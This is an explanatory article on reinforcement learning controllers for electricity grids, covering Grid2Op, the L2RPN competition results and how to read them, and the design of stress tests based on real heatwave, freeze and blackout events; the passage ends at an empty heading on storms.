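# Reinforcement learning controllers for power grids and how they fail in rare extreme events

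## What a grid controller does and what makes an event extreme

An electricity grid carries power from generators to customers through a network of lines that meet at substations. Human operators keep the network within its physical limits by switching lines in and out, changing connections inside substations and ordering power plants to produce more or less. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns what to do in each situation by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that could advise the operators or take over part of their work. Much of this effort dates from 2019, when the French transmission operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions on simulated grids.

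Research on reinforcement learning for power grids relies mostly on simulators, and very little of it has been tried on a real grid. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found that learning on real equipment is rare and happens mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy systems.

### Limits, relays and cascades

Current heats a line, and the heating grows with the square of the current. A hot line expands and sags, and electricity can then jump from it to the ground, so every line has a thermal limit, which shifts somewhat with the weather. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper for L2RPN, traces the 2003 blackout in North America to such a flashover. Operators also have to hold the voltage at each substation near its nominal value, within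 about 90 to 110 percent, and match generation to consumption at every moment. The system frequency, 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, drops when generation falls short and rises when there is too much. The white paper estimates that a deviation of roughly 2 Hz would probably bring down a whole grid.

The loading ratio, written ρ, is the current on a line divided by the maximum current it may carry continuously. A line is overloaded when ρ is above 1. Heat grows with the square of the current, so a 20 percent overload (ρ = 1.2) produces 44 percent more heat than the line produces at its limit.

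Protection relays measure the current or voltage at a piece of equipment and automatically open, or trip, a circuit breaker when the reading goes too far out of range. They commonly trip after a delay for moderate overloads and instantly for severe ones. Tripping a line protects it, but the power it carried immediately shifts to the remaining paths and may overload them. A cascade occurs when each lost line overloads others until supply fails. One of the last defences against a cascade is load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers so that the rest keep their supply.

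A grid can look healthy and still be close to that point. For example, suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW to a city. (At a steady voltage, megawatts can stand in for current.) Each line carries 80 MW, so ρ = 0.8 and nothing is overloaded. If one line trips, the other two carry 120 MW each, at ρ = 1.2. If nobody relieves them and one of these trips too, the last line would have to carry 240 MW, at ρ = 2.4, so it fails and the city loses its supply.

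The N-1 security rule guards against this by requiring the grid to keep working within limits after the loss of any single component. Only 200 MW was N-1 secure here, because two surviving lines can carry no more. Under the N-k version of the rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any k components, n identical lines with a limit of C each can carry up to (n − k)C, or (n − k)/n of their total capacity. Three lines can therefore be loaded to two thirds of capacity if they must survive one loss and one third if they must survive two, so protection against double faults would leave most of the corridor's capacity unused.

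Real networks are meshes of unequal lines, so the lost flow does not divide evenly. Engineers estimate the split with line-outage distribution factors. If line e trips while carrying a flow f(e), the new flow on line ℓ is f(ℓ) + L·f(e). The factor L is the share that line ℓ takes of any power sent between the two ends of e, divided by one minus the share that e itself takes. In the example each line takes a third, so L = (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and the new flow is 80 + 40 = 120 MW. For the last remaining line the divisor is zero, since removing it splits the network. The factors ignore voltage and losses. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) use the factors to shortlist actions for a controller with no learned decision rule, then check the shortlist with a full power-flow simulation.

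### Congestion, voltage and frequency

The main task in L2RPN is relieving congestion. A moderately overloaded line usually takes some minutes to trip, so a controller that decides every five minutes can still help. Its cheap option is a topology action, which means switching a line in or out, or changing which busbar equipment connects to inside a substation, so that power takes other routes. (A busbar is the common conductor to which lines, generators and loads attach.) Redispatch (ordering power plants to change their output) and curtailment (ordering wind or solar plants to produce less) cost more, because they disrupt the plans of the plants' owners, who expect payment.

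*Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) argues that switching costs little because the remote-controlled breakers already exist and often withstand tens of thousands of operations. That may be a little optimistic, since *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark designed with several transmission operators, notes that there is still debate about how often operators can switch each component without degrading it.

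Keeping voltage steady depends on reactive power, the part of the power that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Mechanically switched equipment adjusts reactive power over minutes or hours, while the power electronics in solar plants and batteries can respond in seconds or less. *Two-Timescale Voltage Control in Distribution Grids Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is named for this difference in speed.

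Frequency control leaves the least time to act. The first automatic response to a lost power plant has to act within seconds, and *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) applies learning to that response and aims to guarantee stability. If the response is too weak, relays or an emergency controller must shed load, also within seconds. Learning is attractive here because training can happen offline. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) points to emergency controllers trained this way so that they can respond in real time, when there is too little time to solve a large optimisation problem.

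These differences in speed limit what a test result can show. For example, good results on overloads at five-minute intervals are no evidence that a policy can handle a frequency collapse that takes ten seconds.

### Reinforcement learning, with the grid as the example

At each step, a congestion controller receives a state consisting of generator output, demand at the loads, line loading ratios and the current substation layout. It then takes an action, such as moving two lines to the other busbar at one substation, and receives a new state and a reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. It is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. This setup is called a Markov decision process, meaning that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies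 with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), describes how it applies to power grids.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward 24 hours (288 steps) away counts for about 5.5 percent as much as an immediate one, so a precaution taken this evening against tomorrow evening's peak earns almost no credit.

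The designer of a controller has to choose its reward. *RL2Grid* uses a weighted sum, R = w₁R(survive) + w₂R(overload) + w₃R(cost). The survival term adds a constant for every step the grid stays up. The overload term rewards spare capacity on the lines, turns negative when they are overloaded and includes a fixed penalty for disconnected lines. The cost term penalizes redispatch and energy lost as heat. The choice of weights affects which policy counts as best.

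The search is large even on small grids. Marchesini and colleagues count 55 possible busbar actions at one substation with four lines, two generators and a load, and more than 65,000 configurations at a single substation in their bigger networks. No program can try everything everywhere, so it learns from the states it happens to visit. Many methods do so by a simple correction. After moving from state s to state s′ and collecting reward r, the program adjusts its estimate:

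V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a small learning rate. The estimate for a state improves only when training passes through that state, or through others that the neural network treats as similar. Conditions that differ from those the controller met in training are off-distribution. The policy still produces an action there, with the same fluency as anywhere else, and nothing in its training has tested whether the action is any good.

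Even conditions that appear in training can have little effect on a policy's average return if they are rare. Suppose one scenario in a thousand contains a certain kind of storm, and a policy that fails in the storm loses the whole return for that scenario. Its average return drops by a tenth of one percent. Ordinary training noise can easily hide so small a difference, so two policies may look equally good even though one of them always fails in the storm. Su and colleagues point out that most grid limits, by contrast, have to hold at every instant.

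### How Grid2Op runs a scenario

Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, has carried every L2RPN competition since the first. A scenario is one simulated stretch of grid operation, often a week or a month, in steps that usually stand for five minutes. The Grid2Op documentation explains the choice: the simulator concentrates on decisions that a human could make today, roughly minute by minute, and does not aim to reproduce fast automatic controls. Unplanned outages come from an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning to imitate faults or attacks. Inside each step, events follow an order that Grid2Op's description of its decision process lays down:

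1. The simulator takes the controller's action and loads the next values of demand and generation from a prepared time series. The controller does not receive the later part of the series, though it may get a forecast.
2. It works out what each generator must produce after any redispatch, curtailment or use of storage. If the generators cannot physically do it, for example because a plant cannot change its output that fast, the scenario ends.
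3. A solver computes the flows, leaving out any line that maintenance or the opponent has removed. If the equations have no solution, the scenario ends.
4. Emulated relays disconnect every line that has been overloaded for too long or that exceeds a higher, instant-trip threshold. After any disconnection the solver runs again, and the check repeats until no further line trips.
5. The simulator updates its counters and passes the new state to the controller.

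The loop in item 4 means that a fast cascade can run from the first trip to collapse between two decisions.

According to Grid2Op's *Parameters* page, a line may by default stay overloaded for two steps, and the page uses 2.0 as an example of the instant-trip threshold. If the opponent removes one line from the three-line corridor under these settings, the other two go to ρ = 1.2, and the controller has about ten minutes to relieve the overload. If it fails, both lines trip in the same step because they are identical and use up their allowance together. If one of them had failed earlier for another reason, the last would have jumped to ρ = 2.4 and tripped at once.

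The rules also limit how quickly a controller can act, so it may identify the right changes and still not have time to make them all. By default, it can reconfigure one substation and change the status of one line per step, and a line that the relays have disconnected stays out for ten steps, or 50 minutes. A cooldown can also force the controller to wait before it acts again on the same equipment. The cooldown is off by default, but Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, set it to three steps for the first competition, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe the same setting in the 2026 challenge. That challenge allows one substation change and one line operation in each region of the grid, which matters a good deal when faults occur in several places.

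A scenario also ends early if a load or generator is disconnected, or if the network splits into islands. An introductory notebook from Grid2Op (2020) explains that without such rules, a policy of disconnecting every line would look perfect, because no current would flow and no line could overheat. The survival rate is the share of a scenario's time steps that pass before the simulated grid collapses.

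The usual competition rules are harsher than reality in one respect, because losing one load ends the scenario, whereas real operators can shed part of the demand and keep everyone else supplied. Grid2Op is more forgiving in other respects. In the L2RPN tasks, the simulator handles voltage and the balance of generation and load. Van der Sar and colleagues also observe that the basic rules amount to N-0, meaning that the grid must stay within limits as it stands, with no allowance for the next failure, while real transmission operators typically hold to N-1.

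*RL2Grid* includes a rule, modelled on operators' habits and earlier competition entries, that takes no action while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity. With 240 MW on the three-line corridor and ρ at 0.8, the rule would do nothing, while an operator bound by N-1 would already have acted. Marchesini and colleagues list further gaps between simulator and practice: real networks have hundreds or thousands of buses (the electrical nodes where equipment connects), the time series are synthetic, and operators do everything they can to prevent overheating instead of waiting for a relay to trip the line. Grid2Op's documentation describes the software as a research testbed that nobody has tested in production.

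### What counts as a rare extreme event

A rare extreme event, in the full sense, has three features: it seldom happens in the real world, several things fail together, and its conditions were absent from the controller's training. People also use the phrase loosely for a great storm, a blackout or a bad day on a benchmark, but anyone judging a learned controller needs to consider these features separately. Rarity and joint failure are properties of the event, but absence from training also depends on the controller, so the same heatwave can fall outside one controller's training distribution but within another's.

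Ordinary conditions can be missing from a controller's training data. For the first L2RPN competition, Marot and colleagues drew demand and generation only from winter months, because demand peaks then. For a controller trained only on this data, a July afternoon with strong sun and modest demand would have been outside the training distribution. The loss of a single line, which is common on real grids, would also have been outside it. The organisers did not include line losses because outages would usually have made the task impossible on a network of 14 substations.

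Several failures at once can also be routine. In the 2026 challenge, each region has its own opponent, which disconnects a line nominally every 32 hours and keeps it out for two hours on average, so each region is missing a line about a sixteenth of the time. If the schedules are independent, any two given regions are both missing a line about 1/256 of the time, or some 40 minutes a week. A controller trained under these rules therefore encounters double outages regularly. However, the opponent chooses only from a fixed list of lines, and within a region it is four times as likely to target the most heavily loaded line on the list as the least loaded. It never disconnects a line that is not on the list, even if that line's failure would be ordinary on a real grid.

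An event can be rare without having either of the other features. For example, deliberate attacks on a single transmission line seldom happen on most grids, but an opponent can stage one in every training scenario. A real attack would then be a single fault that the controller has trained on many times.

Joint failures tend to be rare because the probabilities of independent faults multiply. If two lines are each out of service for one hour in a thousand, both should be out at once for one hour in a million. A storm that crosses both lines breaks this independence, and the real figure can then be far higher. Calling an event rare based on the multiplication alone is a common mistake.

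The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal had all three features, at least for a controller trained in Grid2Op. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, called it the first of its kind and attributed it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid disconnections of generators. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), generators producing 355 MW tripped at 12:32:57, another 727 MW tripped at 12:33:16, and a further 928 MW one second later. Those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher, which tripped more generators. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

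The existing defences were built for other emergencies. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop the overvoltage, because disconnecting demand unloads the lines, which tends to raise voltage further. About 42 percent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, equipment that lowers voltage, was still unconnected at 12:32, and operators could not connect it by hand in time. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the operators' coordination calculations had shown the system to be N-1 secure throughout that morning. It puts the full blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first large trip.

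Fabrizio (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, identifies line overload as the primary cause of blackouts in Grid2Op, whose built-in relays respond to current. In Spain, lightly loaded lines contributed to the blackout, so ρ would have given a controller little indication that it should act. A controller that makes one decision every five minutes would probably not have made any before the power failed.

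## Reading competition and benchmark results

Published results for learned grid controllers are normally competition scores or survival rates from simulation, usually in Grid2Op or its predecessor. These figures mean little unless the reader knows the size of the grid, which actions the controller could take, whether lines failed without warning, and how long the grid would have lasted with no intervention. The L2RPN competitions changed all of these between editions.

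### The competitions from 2019 to 2026

The first competition used a test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, and it allowed only topology actions. Marot and colleagues, who organised it, tested the entries on ten secret scenarios lasting one to three days. At every step each line earned points for its spare capacity. If m = max(0, 1 − ρ) is the margin on a line, the line contributed

f(m) = 1 − (1 − m)²

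which works out as 1 − ρ² for a line within its limit and zero for an overloaded one. Three lines at ρ = 0.8 would earn 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 points per step. A blackout at any point reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero.

This score is a poor training reward because a line at 101 percent of its limit and a line at 150 percent both score zero. A program trained on the score alone therefore gets no feedback on whether it is reducing an overload. One of the winning teams trained on its own reward, which penalized overloads heavily.

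Three teams finished all ten scenarios, but ten short scenarios were a limited test. When the organisers later ran the leading agents on a larger batch of month-long training scenarios, one winner failed in five of them, another failed in eleven, and there was one scenario that none of the agents completed.

The later editions, which van der Sar and colleagues trace in their survey, grew quickly. The names in the table are the host conferences or university.

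| Edition | Substations | Actions | Opponent | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 IJCNN | 14 | Topology | No | Two winners: a neural network alone, and a network with simulation and fixed rules |
| 2020 WCCI | 36 | Topology | No | Graph neural network with a rule for reconnecting lines |
| 2020 NeurIPS, robustness | 36 | Topology, redispatch | Yes | Evolved neural network with simulation and rules |
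| 2020 NeurIPS, adaptability | 118 | Topology, redispatch | No | Same team and method |
| 2021 ICAPS | 36 | Topology, redispatch | Yes | Neural network with simulation, rules and emergency redispatch |
| 2022 WCCI | 118 | Topology, redispatch, curtailment, storage | Yes | AlphaZero-style tree search with a separate redispatch optimiser |
| 2023 Delft | 118 | As in 2022 | Yes | Neural network with simulation, rules and a redispatch optimiser |

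The move from 14 to 36 substations raised the number of possible busbar actions from under 200 to 66,810. The second contest of 2020 added an opponent that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The 2021 edition also scored how well an agent warned a human operator. In 2022 the organisers added batteries and raised wind and solar to 40 percent of the energy mix, and the 2023 edition repeated that task. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) dates the annual series from 2019 to 2023. The latest edition, the 2026 challenge, has a separate opponent in each region.

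### What a score of 59 means

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers of the 2020 NeurIPS contest replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a scale based on operating cost. An immediate blackout scores −100, lasting as long as a controller that does nothing scores 0, and finishing the scenario scores 80. A controller can earn up to 20 more points by also reducing the energy lost as heat. A team's result is its average over 24 week-long scenarios.

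A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 points for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. No team earned any of the last 20 points, so the practical maximum was 80, and a score of 59 does not mean that the agent survived 59% of the weeks or of the time. In nine of the 24 robustness weeks, no agent reached the end. An agent that finished the other 15 would have earned at most 50 points from them (15 × 80/24), so at least nine of Baidu's robustness points came from weeks that ended in a blackout.

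Partial credit is reasonable for comparing designs, since a controller that fails on Saturday has probably done something better than one that fails on Monday, but an operator would count both weeks as failures.

The difficulty of the task also accounts for some of the missing points. The organisers judged four of the nine unfinished weeks feasible with topology actions alone, and three feasible only with redispatch as well. The other two looked nearly impossible without load shedding or voltage control, which were not available under the rules.

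The opponent alone can greatly lower an agent's score. An agent built for the earlier 2020 contest scored 58.21 on that contest's scenarios and 19.10 on the robustness scenarios, and according to Marot and colleagues the two competitions differed only in the opponent. Agents that had trained with the opponent lost fewer points. A score from a contest without unplanned outages is therefore weak evidence of how the same controller would handle them.

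### Why winners combine learning with search and fixed rules

Grid2Op lets a controller simulate an action before committing to it. The simulation gives the expected loading of the lines at the next step but can't predict an attack. All ten of the best teams on both tracks in 2020 used it, including every team with a learned policy. They also cut the list of possible actions to 1,000 or fewer. In Baidu's agent, which was typical, a neural network gave each action on the list a probability. The agent then simulated the most probable actions and carried out the one with the lowest risk to the lines.

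The trained neural network is useful here because it saves time. It is usually compared with a greedy controller, which involves no learning. Whenever a line is near its limit, the greedy controller simulates every action on its list and takes the best. On the 14-substation grid, van der Sar and colleagues measured about 370 milliseconds for a greedy decision over 133 actions and 2 milliseconds for a trained network. At the same speed per action, checking all 66,810 busbar actions on the 36-substation grid would take about three minutes per decision, and longer in practice because a bigger grid takes longer to solve. The 2020 contest limited an entry's computing time to 30 minutes.

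Simulation catches many of the network's mistakes. A policy that is good on average can still propose a harmful action in an unfamiliar state, and a check one step ahead will reveal the overload if it appears immediately. But the check misses actions that look good now and leave the grid in a bad position two hours later. In the 2019 tests, the greedy controller tended to get stuck this way.

Most winning entries since 2020 also contain some version of these rules:

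- Do nothing while every line is comfortably below its limit.
- Reconnect a lost line as soon as the simulator permits.
- Return substations to their original layout once the grid is calm.

With the first rule, the policy does not have to learn that doing nothing is usually right, so its training can concentrate on the states where a decision matters. One of the 2019 winners stayed idle while all lines were below 80 percent of their limits. Later designers set higher thresholds, and the median in the survey's 118-substation entries is 98 percent.

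The benchmark seems to encourage controllers to wait until lines are close to their limits before acting. Van der Sar and colleagues varied the threshold for controllers trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common learning method that keeps each change to the policy small. Without an opponent, a controller that trained and acted with a threshold of 80 percent survived 45 percent of the scenario on average, compared with 97 percent for a threshold of 99 percent. The highest threshold also did best when an opponent was attacking lines. This is probably because each extra intervention gives an imperfect policy another chance to do harm, while the survival rate does not penalize running close to the limit. An operator who follows the N-1 rule could not accept running that close to the limit, so the setting that scores best on the benchmark may be unsuitable for a control room.

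Two second-placed entries help show how much learning adds to an agent's score. On the robustness track, Huawei's team built its agent in stages. A search over about 200 selected actions scored 40 to 45, a network trained to imitate that search scored about 40, and further reinforcement learning brought the network close to 50. On the adaptability track, the second-placed entry used no learning. It ran simulations over an ordered list of 200 actions and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu.

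In the 2022 competition, the second- and third-placed teams did not use learning in their final entries. The runner-up had tried reinforcement learning but could not get better results with it. The third team, from Honda Research Institute Europe, picked 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch, and at each step chose whatever reduced the highest line loading most. Learning-based entries have won most of the contests, but a good search can sometimes perform about as well.

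The winners of 2022 and 2023 also divided the work by type of action, with a learned component proposing topology changes and a conventional optimiser calculating redispatch. In the 2022 entry, the optimiser took over when topology changes could not clear the congestion. If redispatch alone also failed, the agent tried it together with the five best topology changes.

### RL2Grid: standard methods with and without the rules

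*RL2Grid* removes most of this machinery. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning methods alone and then with fixed rules added, which shows how much the rules contribute. In the runs below, the controller chose among the 50 topology actions that had kept the grid running longest in a 72-hour simulation exercise. The "idle" rule takes no action while all lines are below 95 percent of capacity. The "recovery" rule uses these quiet periods to restore the grid's original layout. The figures are survival rates, where 1 means the grid survived the full month-long scenario.

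| Grid | Opponent | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations | Yes | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | No | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations with batteries | Yes | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the smallest grid, adding a one-line idle rule takes a controller from surviving about three quarters of the month to nearly always finishing it. The effect is larger for DQN, a method that learns a value for each action and picks the highest: its survival rate rose from 0.07 to 0.86 with the rule. A survival rate reported for "reinforcement learning" may therefore depend heavily on a rule that was not learned, so it is worth checking for one before crediting the algorithm.

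Results were worse on the 36-substation grid, where unaided PPO lasted less than two days on average and the best of the three tested methods lasted about eight days with rules. The table doesn't show how much of this drop comes from the opponent's unexpected outages, because the grids also differ in size, equipment and demand data. With the rules added, PPO scored lower on the 118-substation grid without an opponent than on the one with an opponent.

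Redispatch gave mixed results. PPO with continuous redispatch and curtailment instead of topology actions, and without rules, survived 17% of the month on the smallest grid. On the largest grid with an opponent, it survived 25%, compared with 4% using topology actions alone.

Marchesini and colleagues limited every run to 48 hours of computing. The versions with rules run more slowly, so they completed far fewer training steps and might improve with longer training. The averages come from the end of training, so they do not measure performance on separate test scenarios. The 50-action setting is the easiest in the benchmark, which goes up to 66,978 actions on the 36-substation grid. The 0.29 is best read as what standard methods achieve with a modest computing budget and no simulation search. It cannot be compared with Baidu's 59 points, which come from one-week scenarios and use a different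 scale.

### The same grid with and without an opponent

Van der Sar and colleagues kept the grid fixed and changed the opponent, which makes their experiments easier to interpret. They used the 14-substation grid with scenarios of 8,064 steps, or 28 days. They trained on 80 percent of the scenarios, set aside 10 percent for the final comparison and repeated each training run with five random seeds. The basic PPO controller had 133 busbar actions, a 95 percent threshold and the rule for reconnecting lines. The opponent's settings came from earlier work on a similar 14-substation grid. Each PPO controller in the table was tested under the same conditions it was trained in, and "best settings" means a version combining the choices that had done best separately.

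| Controller | Survival without opponent | Survival with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 9.0% |
| PPO, basic | 87.3% | 5.7% |
| PPO, best settings | 96.9% | 8.6% |

No controller finished a scenario with the opponent active. The basic PPO controller lasted about 39 hours on average, compared with 13 hours for doing nothing.

The 5.7 percent partly reflects the severity of the attack, so the PPO rows alone don't establish that learned control collapses as soon as lines fail. The greedy controller, which simulates every action on its list and doesn't depend on training, still lasted only two and a half days. Van der Sar and colleagues suspect that the opponent is too harsh. Another research group had found that losing certain lines makes this grid almost inoperable, and had restricted its attacks to other lines.

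One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the gap between doing nothing and greedy search the learned controller closes. Without an opponent, it closes (87.3 − 20.9)/(100 − 20.9), or 84 percent. With the opponent, it closes (5.74 − 1.92)/(9.03 − 1.92), or 54 percent. By this measure, the learned controller still does worse when lines fail, but the decline is much smaller than the drop in its score from 87 to 6. Greedy search is only a convenient reference point, since a controller that plans several steps ahead could do better.

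The reconnection rule accounts for about half of PPO's gain under attack. Doing nothing gave 1.9 percent, PPO trained and tested without the rule gave 3.8, and PPO with the rule gave 5.7. Without an opponent, the rule made almost no difference, because few lines were ever out of service.

The opponent can change which design performs better. Limiting PPO to nine actions chosen for robustness cut its survival from 87 to 56 percent without the opponent, but raised it from 5.7 to 6.9 percent with the opponent. The gain is only about eight hours, but a team that tuned its controller without the opponent would have rejected the option that survives longer with it.

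### The AlphaZero-style agent of 2026

AlphaZero is a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The 2022 L2RPN winner adapted the idea to grids, and in August 2026 Zetto and colleagues published a systematic study of it on the 14-substation grid. Their agent starts a search whenever a line exceeds 98 percent of its limit. The search builds a tree of possible action sequences, using up to 250 simulations for each decision. At each branching point it follows the action a with the highest value of

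Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average reward the search has found so far after taking action a in state s, and P(s,a) is the probability the neural network assigns to that action. N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts the times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that have a high probability or that the search has hardly explored, and it shrinks as the search tries the action more often. When the search ends, the action that led to the longest survival becomes the network's training example.

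The best version used the simplest reward, which was 1 for every step the grid stayed up and 0 on failure. It survived an average of 7,937 of the scenario's 8,064 steps, or 98.43 percent. The researchers' own run of PPO with the best settings from van der Sar and colleagues reached 91.80 percent.

The 2026 paper describes no opponent, so its result should be compared with results from grids without one, where van der Sar and colleagues had already completed every test scenario using greedy search. Even this comparison is only approximate, because the two studies' scenarios or settings must differ. Both use a standard 14-substation grid, but an agent that does nothing survives 10.5 percent of the time in the 2026 study and 20.9 percent in the earlier one.

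The 98.43 percent is also an average of four training runs, each taken at its peak. The paper's text describes the evaluation scenarios as held out from training, but the caption of its results table describes them as training scenarios.

The search peaked almost as high without the network's guidance, at 7,220 steps against 7,250 for a guided version that needed much more training to perform well. Zetto and colleagues ask whether good grid control depends more on search and physical rules than on the learned policy, and the competition results give this idea some support. Their method took about 40 million training steps, though, against roughly 100,000 for PPO.

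### Synthetic weather, listed outages and averages

These competitions and benchmarks use artificial demand and generation, which Marchesini and colleagues describe as representing ideal conditions. A heatwave that raises demand and lowers line limits on the same afternoon appears in the test only if someone adds it.

The 2020 adaptability track tested agents slightly outside their training data. Participants trained their agents on energy mixes with 10 to 30 percent renewables, and the four test mixes had 17, 22, 27 and 32 percent. The seven scenarios that no agent finished all had 27 or 32 percent. This fits the idea that controllers perform worse near the edge of their training data, but the evidence is ambiguous because 27 percent was within the training range and three of the seven scenarios began with overloads that the organisers later judged impossible to clear.

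Because the opponent disconnects lines only from a fixed list, a good score shows that a controller can handle a sample of those outages at the times they occurred. It does not establish N-1 security. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks check every single failure exhaustively, or use an adversary tailored to the controller under test. This kind of opponent is even less able to represent a failed substation, a wrong sensor reading or a storm that takes out several neighbouring lines.

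Averages hide the failures that matter most to an operator. The AlphaZero-style agent survived a mean of 7,937 steps across 101 scenarios, with a standard deviation of 515. Those figures would roughly fit, for example, 95 complete months and six blackouts, each about a week before the end of the month. In that case, the agent would complete 98 percent of the steps but black out the grid in one month out of seventeen.

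A controller that completes all of 100 independent test months could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 percent a month, or one blackout in just under three years, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This bound applies only to months that resemble those in the test. When comparing controllers under stress, the number of completed scenarios and the worst individual results are more informative than the mean.

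A single score can hide both strong and weak performance by the same agent, as one scenario from the robustness track shows. On a simulated 11 December, the opponent disconnected a major high-voltage line at six in the morning, as demand rose towards a peak at ten. Only Baidu's agent survived the attack. It took 20 actions in four hours, some in combinations of three to five that human operators would find hard to study. A little later the opponent attacked again, and the agent failed to keep the grid running. Marot and colleagues thought a human could most probably have solved this second situation.

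## Designing storm, heatwave and outage tests

The standard Grid2Op scenarios contain no extreme weather, so researchers must build their own tests of how a controller copes with it. Such a test has to change the operating conditions, put equipment out of service and interfere with the measurements that reach the controller. Published tests mostly do only one of these, although real events tend to combine them.

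Official investigations of past blackouts provide realistic numbers for these tests. People and conventional automation, such as relays and fixed control settings, ran the grids in every real event described below. The investigations therefore show what a grid may go through, but are not direct evidence of how a learned controller would respond.

### Heat and cold

Hot weather raises demand, mainly through air conditioning. Hot, still air also cools power lines less, which lowers the current they can safely carry. Many power plants produce less because thermal plants are harder to cool and solar panels lose efficiency.

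In the three-line corridor from the first section, lines rated at 100 MW each carry 240 MW to a city, at ρ = 0.8. If a heatwave raises demand by a fraction d and lowers the ratings by a fraction r, the new loading ratio is

ρ′ = ρ × (1 + d) / (1 − r)

With both at 10 percent, the city draws 264 MW. Each line carries 88 MW against a limit of 90 MW, so ρ rises to about 0.98. If one line then trips, the other two carry 132 MW each and ρ rises to about 1.47. The table repeats the calculation for milder and more severe heat. The last column shows how far the city's draw exceeds the combined limit of the two remaining lines.

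| Demand up and ratings down by | ρ, all lines in service | ρ after one outage | Excess after the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 40 MW |
| 5% | 0.88 | 1.33 | 62 MW |
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.47 | 84 MW |
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.62 | 106 MW |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.80 | 128 MW |

At 10 percent, the controller must handle more than twice as much excess power as on an ordinary day. It may also start late, because the exact figure before the outage is 97.8 percent. A controller that stays idle below 98 percent, a common setting in competition entries, would not yet have acted when the line trips. Running a controller through increasingly severe versions of the test shows roughly where it begins to fail, which is more useful than a single pass or fail result.

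The loss of plant output makes the problem worse. Suppose the city uses 300 MW and a local plant supplies 60 MW of it. If a heatwave raises demand to 330 MW and cuts the plant's output to 54 MW, the lines must carry 276 MW, and ρ reaches 1.02 before anything has failed. A test that changed demand and ratings but not plant output would miss this overload.

ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025) gives data from a heatwave that ended in a blackout across much of the western Balkans. Temperatures reached 35 to 40°C in several cities, and the wind in two of them averaged only 1 to 2 metres per second. Load was about 10 percent above the average for the working week, and air conditioning made up 30 to 35 percent of consumption.

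Two 400 kV lines then short-circuited to the vegetation beneath them, which nobody had trimmed low enough for the current the lines were allowed to carry. In effect, the lines' true limits were lower than their official ones. A tester can imitate this by lowering a line's real limit and leaving the reported ρ unchanged, so that a line reported at 80 percent of its limit trips without warning.

Cold air cools power lines better than warm air, so most of the stress in a winter test has to come from high demand and failing power plants. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint report by the US federal energy regulator (FERC) and the North American reliability organisation (NERC), found that freezing weather hit 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south central United States. For more than two days, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had an average of 34,000 MW of generation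 unavailable, nearly half of its record winter demand.

Operators across the region manually disconnected 23,418 MW of demand, the largest controlled load shedding in US history. FERC (2021) puts the Texas share at 20,000 MW. At least 210 people died during the event, most from causes linked to the power cuts.

Some of the load shedding cut power to natural gas facilities that supplied fuel to power plants. Most simulators take plant availability from a prepared time series, so they can't reproduce this feedback loop. In a faithful test, disconnecting these facilities would cause more plants to fail a few hours later.

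Testers should be careful about treating the worst event on record as an upper limit. FERC and NERC put unplanned generation outages in the February 2021 freeze at 65,622 MW, while the previous largest event, in 2011, reached 14,702 MW. A test based on the 2011 event would have understated the 2021 outages by a factor of more than four.

### Storms and other shared causes

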